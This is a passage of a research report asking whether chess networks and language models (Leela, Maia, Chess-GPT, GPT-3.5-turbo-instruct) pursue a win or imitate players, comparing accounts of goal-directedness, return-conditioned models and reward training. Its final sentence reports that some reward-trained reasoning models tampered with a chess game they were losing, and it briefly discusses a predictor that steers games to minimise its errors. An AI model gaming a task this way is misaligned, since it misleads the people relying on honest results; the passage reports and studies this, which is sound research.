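Look-ahead could also develop in a model trained to imitate human players, because good players think several moves ahead. No published study appears to have found it in a model trained only on human game records. This is weak evidence that such models don't look ahead, because hardly anyone has tested them for it.

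*Decoding Chess Mastery* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2024) is the closest study of a language model. It examined the network that Toshniwal and colleagues had trained on human games. Using the first ten moves of 1,000 games, Davis and Sukthankar found that the early layers already favored moves that the final layer ranked highly. They couldn't determine what the last five of the 12 layers do, but suggested they might help with long-term strategy. They also write that the model doesn't play to win, but they infer this from its training and didn't test it.

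In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) switched off each of Maia-3's attention heads in turn while varying the rating given to the network. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the heads that mattered for forks lay deeper, by an average of 0.5 to 0.9 of a layer out of eight. This is indirect evidence that Maia-3 may calculate further when it predicts stronger players. If it does, the shift should be larger for a mate in three than for a mate in one, but Litman found no clear difference.

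Maia-3 would be a good network for repeating the Leela experiments because it also keeps separate activations for each square. Researchers could swap the activations on a future move's square with the rating set low, then again with it set high. If the square mattered at both ratings but the network still predicted a blunder at the lower one, it would be looking ahead and then predicting that a weak player would miss the move. Chess-GPT would be harder to test this way because it has no fixed place for each square.

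## Pursuing a win or imitating a player: how the cases compare

The look-ahead experiments leave open whether Leela pursues a win, and the same question arises for the weaker models. Carlini wrote that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct isn't playing to win and only produces the most likely continuation of the game record. Someone could accept all his observations and still say the model wants to win but has some odd habits. The disagreement is partly about what it takes to have a goal.

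### The simulator view

On the simulator view, any striving in a language model's text belongs to a character that the model is producing. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, call the model and its sampling procedure a simulator, and the characters simulacra. They were describing chatbots built on models without reinforcement learning. A simulacrum can appear to have beliefs and goals if it convincingly plays a character who has them, but the simulator has none. In a game record, the simulacrum is the player whose move comes next, who may be a grandmaster trying to win or someone playing the Bongcloud opening as a joke.

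The simulator also doesn't commit to one character. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person thinks of an object at the start, but a chatbot only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, the first five moves of a chess game fit players of many strengths. If one samples the sixth move repeatedly at temperature one, some samples will be typical of good players and others of bad ones. The formula for conditional imitation represents this mixture as a sum over strengths.

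*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a language model as predicting what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training text, including any filtering by the developers. Given a prompt, the model infers the circumstances most likely to have produced it and predicts the rest of the text accordingly. If OpenAI kept only games by players rated 1800 or higher, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct would treat even a terrible move as one made by such a player.

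Hubinger and colleagues list other things a language model might be, including an agent whose goal is to minimize its prediction errors. In chess, such an agent would steer games into familiar openings and forced exchanges, where the next moves are easy to predict. Ordinary training does not encourage this, because the model's own moves never become part of the records it learns from. One could still check whether a model chooses forced lines more often than the players in its training data do.

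ChessFormer 1000 is hard to reconcile with the simulator view. Near temperature zero it plays better than anyone in its training data, through a kind of majority vote, so it isn't simulating any one of those players. A defender could reply that the network still only predicts moves and that the sampling rule accounts for the stronger play. But then the simulated player is a composite, and it is less clear whose pursuit of a win its moves reflect.

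Shanahan and colleagues also concede that once role play has real effects, the difference between acting for oneself and playing a character who does so starts to seem unimportant. Someone who loses to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct has lost whether the model was pursuing a win or imitating a player who was. The difference matters more for predicting how the model will play the next game, with a different header or a less sensible opening.

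### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, used a chess computer as his main example of a system that people can treat as having beliefs and desires. In principle, an opponent could predict the computer's moves from its physics or its program, but the best programs of 1971 were already too complicated for that. The opponent does better to ask which move would be most rational, given the aims of chess and the information the computer has. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Taking it is a practical choice, worth making when it yields good predictions, and Dennett doesn't claim that the computer really has desires.

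By this standard, "it wants to win" is a good theory of GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct in most games but a bad one after 2. Ke2. Dennett expects people to lower their opinion of a system's rationality when it plays badly. In this case, it is better to switch to the theory that the model plays what people play in that position, which predicts both the good moves and the joke reply to 2. Ke2.

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. One can describe a system as a device, by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an agent, by the function it optimises. If both are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

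P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

Each term on the right averages over many possible agents or devices, and one version gives shorter descriptions more weight. Orseau and colleagues tested the method on an object moving around a small grid. They also informally discussed AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Its policy network can play well without search, and saying that it wants to win is much simpler than describing it mechanically, which would mostly require a huge list of numbers.

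The same reasoning would apply to Leela's policy network. It is less convincing for models of human play, because we can describe them briefly without using either a goal or a list of numbers. "It plays like a 1500-rated person on Lichess" is nearly as short as "it wants to win", and it also predicts the model's mistakes.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. So as not to require perfect play, they assume that the system picks option d with a probability proportional to

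exp(β × U(d))

where U(d) is the expected value of the option for the goal, and β is how reliably the system prefers better options. They then use whichever β predicts the choices best. In their example, a mouse turns towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The goal hypothesis predicts its choices with an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69.

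An invented chess example applies this measure to an imitator. Suppose every position has one winning move and one losing move, and half the positions are plain while the other half contain a tempting mistake. Weak players find the winning move 90% of the time in plain positions and 30% of the time in tempting ones. Masters find it 98% of the time in plain positions and 90% in tempting ones. A model imitates both groups perfectly, and a header tells it which group to imitate. The last two columns show how much each hypothesis improves on random guessing.

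| Players named in the header | "It wants to win" | "It imitates these players" |
|---|---|---|
| Weak players | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Masters | 0.47 | 0.48 |

When the header names weak players, the goal hypothesis is almost useless, because a single β can't explain why the model plays so well in one kind of position and so badly in the other. When the header names masters, the two hypotheses score almost the same. The network's weights are the same in both rows, so the score describes the network together with its prompt.

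MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends heavily on which outcomes one measures. A system without randomness gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be pointless. For chess, the outcome would have to be the result of the game. Their basic measure also gives a system that always loses the same score as one that always wins, though they mention an adjustment that would make the loser's score negative.

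Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In a maze without cheese, an observer can't tell a mouse that wants cheese from one that is just wandering. Lost chess positions pose a similar problem. Against a perfect opponent, every move loses, so a stubborn defender scores no better than a player who moves at random. To measure the value of the defence, one has to allow for the opponent's mistakes.

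Another objection is that goals can be more or less specific. Winning a tennis match by a certain margin, for example, is a more specific goal than just winning it. DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network reliably keeps its predicted chance of winning high but sometimes fails to give checkmate. It therefore pursues a win if the goal is to keep that chance high, but not reliably if the goal is to give checkmate.

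Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss a proposal by Everitt and colleagues to first estimate a system's ability and then measure how much of it the system uses. This helps with weak play, because it would distinguish Maia-2 set to a rating of 1100, which leaves knowledge unused, from the original Maia 1100, which may lack that knowledge. It helps less with strong play, because a model that imitates masters would use its full ability, just as a model that pursues a win would.

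### Would the system adapt if other moves won?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A mouse that goes right because the cheese is usually there will go left if somebody starts putting the cheese on the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly wouldn't change its shape for a wider pipe, so it isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues object that the method in *Agents and Devices* considers only what a system actually does, so it might count the rock as an agent.

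The working definition of pursuing a win is a version of this idea. Testing it requires separating the moves the likely player would choose from the moves that win. The Bongcloud and the absurd move histories changed what the likely player would do, but not which moves win. The definition in *Discovering Agents* calls for the opposite experiment, which changes the winning moves and keeps the likely player the same.

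If stalemate, normally a draw, became a win for the side that leaves its opponent without a legal move, Chess-GPT and Leela's policy network would both play as before, because their weights are fixed after training. Neither is therefore an agent under the causal definition. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a policy trained by reinforcement learning usually isn't an agent, but that the policy together with its training process is.

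Leela and Chess-GPT differ once training is included. If Leela's developers changed the stalemate rule and restarted self-play, Leela would learn to aim for stalemate without any human examples. Chess-GPT, retrained on the old records, would learn nothing new. It would change only after people had adapted to the new rule and Lichess had published their games. DeepMind's network is in between, because someone would have to give Stockfish the new rule and have it re-evaluate all the positions.

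A system can adapt only if it can get information about the change, which the network in the Horde tournament could not. For a language model, the header could include a line about the new stalemate rule. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct would probably have ignored such a line, since hardly any game records contain one. A general reasoning model from 2026 might well use it, and would then pass the test without retraining.

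A milder experiment would keep the rules and change the opponent, using a prompt with ten earlier games in which the opponent fell for the same trap. A system pursuing a win should set the trap again, but an imitator might too, because people repeat what works. Hubinger and colleagues describe the same difficulty in testing language models for goal-seeking, since a predictor imitating an agent will also behave like one. They suggest using people as a baseline, because a model that behaves much more like an agent than people do probably isn't just predicting people. In chess, the baseline has to be how often people set the trap rather than how well they play, because ChessFormer shows that a model can outplay the players it was trained on without having a goal.

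### The cases side by side

| Model | Does play depend on the move history? | On the implied rating? | On temperature? | Training signal for winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Yes, it solved half as many puzzles after absurd histories | Unclear, no test with low-rated headers | Yes, over 200 rating points | None known |
| Chess-GPT | Yes, it is far weaker after random moves | Yes, judging by the skill vector | Not compared | None |
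| Maia-2 | No, it receives none | Yes, in up to 22% of positions | Not compared | None for its choice of moves |
| ChessFormer | Not tested | Not tested | Yes, it beats its players only at low temperature | None |
| DeepMind's network | No, it receives none | No, it receives none | No, it always plays the highest-valued move | Indirect, from Stockfish's evaluations |
| Leela's policy network | Barely | No, it receives none | Not compared | Indirect, from a search that tries to win |

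The temperature column is the least useful, since more random sampling would also weaken a system pursuing a win. Maia-2's "no" in the history column isn't evidence that it pursues a win, because it never receives the game history. Its rating labels show that it imitates players.

The accounts of what it takes to have a goal give different verdicts on some of these models:

| Case | Simulator view: whose goal is it? | Intentional stance: does "it wants to win" predict best? | Causal definition: what adapts if other moves win? |
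|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct after 2. Ke2 | A joking player's | No | The people who play the games |
| Maia-2, rating 1100 | A weak player's | No, it predicts too few blunders | The people who play the games |
| Maia-2, rating 2000 | A strong player's | Better than at 1100, though imitation still predicts more | The people who play the games |
| Leela's policy network | The search's | Mostly yes | Self-play training |

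The accounts disagree most about Leela's policy network. On the intentional stance, the network wants to win, because no other short description predicts its moves as well. On the causal definition, the trained network isn't an agent at all. On the simulator view, the network predicts the result of a search, and the search pursues the win. All three verdicts are compatible with the same facts because they answer different questions. The first is about how to predict the network's next move, the second about what would happen under new rules, and the third about where its good moves come from.

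The disagreement is different for Maia-2. Changing its rating input makes the goal hypothesis much better or worse, but the answer under the causal definition is the same for every rating. If having a goal is supposed to be a lasting property of a network, the causal answer seems more sensible here.

### Asking a model for a win

A predictor can also produce play that looks goal-directed if its input contains the desired result. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained such a model on sequences of states and actions. Before each action, the sequence contains the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards still to come:

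R(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(H)

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and H is the last step. During training, R(t) is the reward the recorded player went on to collect. After training, the user enters the return they want, and the model produces the actions that tended to accompany it. On Atari games and other tasks, this approach did as well as or better than leading reinforcement-learning methods of the time that also learned from fixed records. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal model of this type as a family of policies, one for each return a user might request.

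Chess has a reward only at the end, so the return-to-go is the same at every move. A PGN header already contains it. When "1-0" stands above the moves, a model that has learned from full records should favour moves that White played in games White won. By Bayes' rule,

P(move | win) = P(move) × P(win | move) / P(win)

Suppose that White has a sound move, which players choose 80% of the time and which wins 50% of games, and a trap, which they choose 20% of the time and which wins 60%. The overall chance of winning is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 60% = 52%. Given a win, the probability of the trap is

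(0.2 × 0.6) / 0.52 ≈ 23%

A system that maximised its chance of winning would set the trap every time and win 60% of its games. The model, when asked for a win, sets the trap only slightly more often than people do, which raises its chance of winning from 52% to 52.3%. Lowering the temperature reduces that chance here, because the sound move is still its most likely choice at 77%, and near temperature zero it almost never sets the trap.

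The result line has a larger effect when one of the moves is a gross mistake. In the short game at the start of the report, Black had to stop a mate on f7. Suppose that 60% of players at that level blunder with 3... Nf6 and that only 5% of them go on to win, while the other 40% stop the mate and win half their games. If the header gives Black as the winner, the probability of the blunder falls from 60% to 13%, and a model that plays its most probable move will now avoid it. An imitator with a favorable result line can therefore look very much like a system pursuing a win, so long as the alternatives are bad enough. (GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct showed little sign of using the result line in this way.)

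### Luck that looks like skill

A player can win a recorded game without playing well. Hubinger and colleagues stress that learning about a later event changes what a predictor should infer about earlier ones. If somebody finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably there yesterday. Similarly, "1-0" suggests both that White was strong and that Black was weak. A model that infers a weak opponent may choose moves that work only against weak opponents.

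*Decision Transformer* and its relatives have this problem wherever chance affects the outcome. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) illustrates it with Connect Four, in which players drop pieces into columns to get four in a row. The opponent plays perfectly, except that it occasionally fails to block the rightmost column. The first player can always win with correct play. Stacking four pieces in the rightmost column wins faster, but only if the opponent fails to block. All the very quick wins in the data come from this gamble, so a model asked for a quick win will take it and usually fail. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) finds more generally that the method is reliable only under fairly strict conditions, including that chance has little influence on what happens.

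The opponent's mistakes introduce chance into chess, as dice do in other games. Suppose that sound play wins 90% of the time but never within ten moves, while a trap wins within ten moves 5% of the time and otherwise loses. A model asked for a ten-move win will always set the trap and will lose 95% of its games.

Asking only for a win is safer. Multiplying each move's probability by its chance of winning can't make the results worse on average if the model predicts accurately, samples at temperature one and faces opponents like those in its data. The last condition fails against an engine. If Stockfish spots the trap in the earlier example and the trap wins only 20% of the time, the header still raises the model's probability of setting it to 23%. A system that pursued a win and had an accurate model of its opponent would stop setting the trap.

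Asking a model for a good result also can't give it skill that its training data lacks. In tests on simulated movement tasks, a *Decision Transformer* model trained on random behaviour achieved only 4% of what one trained on expert data did. Allie had the same problem when its developers set its rating to 2500.

### Does imitating winners build in their aim?

There is a good argument that a network trained to predict strong players' moves pursues a win. Strong players make all sorts of moves, but their moves tend to win. To predict them in new positions, a network needs some way of working out which moves are good, and the look-ahead experiments suggest that Leela's policy network has one. The better the players are, the less their moves differ from the winning ones, and with perfect players the difference disappears. If a network works out the winning move and then plays it, saying that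 it is "only predicting" someone who wants to win seems to add nothing.

The best reply is that a system aiming to win would use its knowledge of what wins in every game, whatever the text or the label. After random opening moves, Chess-GPT plays well below the strength it can reach with the skill vector. Maia-2 represents a threat and then predicts the move of a player who overlooks it. A chess coach who predicts a pupil's next move also has to see both the best move and the likely mistake, and needn't want the pupil to play either. These networks use their knowledge of what wins to predict moves, and whether they play winning moves depends on whom they are predicting.

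The reply works because these networks learned from players of very different strengths. A network trained only on equally strong players who always tried to win would never have needed to predict any other kind of play, so it might have no other way of playing. Leela's policy network is close to this, since it learned only from a search aimed at winning. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct may partly fit this description if OpenAI filtered its training games by rating, although its response to the Bongcloud shows that it could still predict a joke.

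The reply therefore seems right for Chess-GPT and Maia-2. For Leela, defenders of the reply have to rely instead on the causal definition and point out that the trained network would keep playing the same moves if those moves stopped winning. That is true, but a person with equally fixed habits might still want to win, so it is weaker evidence against a goal than the behaviour of Chess-GPT and Maia-2.

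### Training with a reward for winning

Training with a reward differs from imitation in where it stops. Take the position with the sound move and the trap again, and let p be the probability that the model sets the trap. Next-token prediction minimises

−0.2 log p − 0.8 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 20%, the rate at which people set it. If the model sets the trap more often than that, training pushes p back down. Training with a win as the reward maximises

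0.6p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.1p

which is highest at p = 100%. The players' habits don't appear in this formula, and a change in what wins would change the result directly.

Many methods are a mixture of the two. They reward winning but penalise departures from human play, as Allie's search does. If U(a) is the reward for move a, p(a) is its probability under imitation and λ is the weight of the penalty, the best compromise plays each move with a probability proportional to

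p(a) × exp(U(a)/λ)

If the reward is the logarithm of the chance of winning and λ is 1, reinforcement learning with this penalty is equivalent to asking an imitator for a win, and the model plays the trap with 23% probability. That probability rises to 52% at λ = 1/8 and approaches 100% as λ approaches zero. Hubinger and colleagues therefore treat some training of this kind as another way to condition a predictor, though they are unsure whether this describes chat models trained on human feedback well.

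Repeatedly imitating winners leads to the same result: the process comes to select whatever wins, even though each round only imitates. Suppose a model learns only from won games, plays new games, learns from the ones it wins, and repeats the process. If each move's chance of winning stays fixed, the model plays the trap 23% of the time after one round, 52% after eight and 99% after 33.

A reward for winning can also encourage behaviour that no game record contains. In 2025, researchers reported that some reasoning models, which were trained partly with rewards for completing tasks, tampered with a chess game they were losing instead of looking for better moves.
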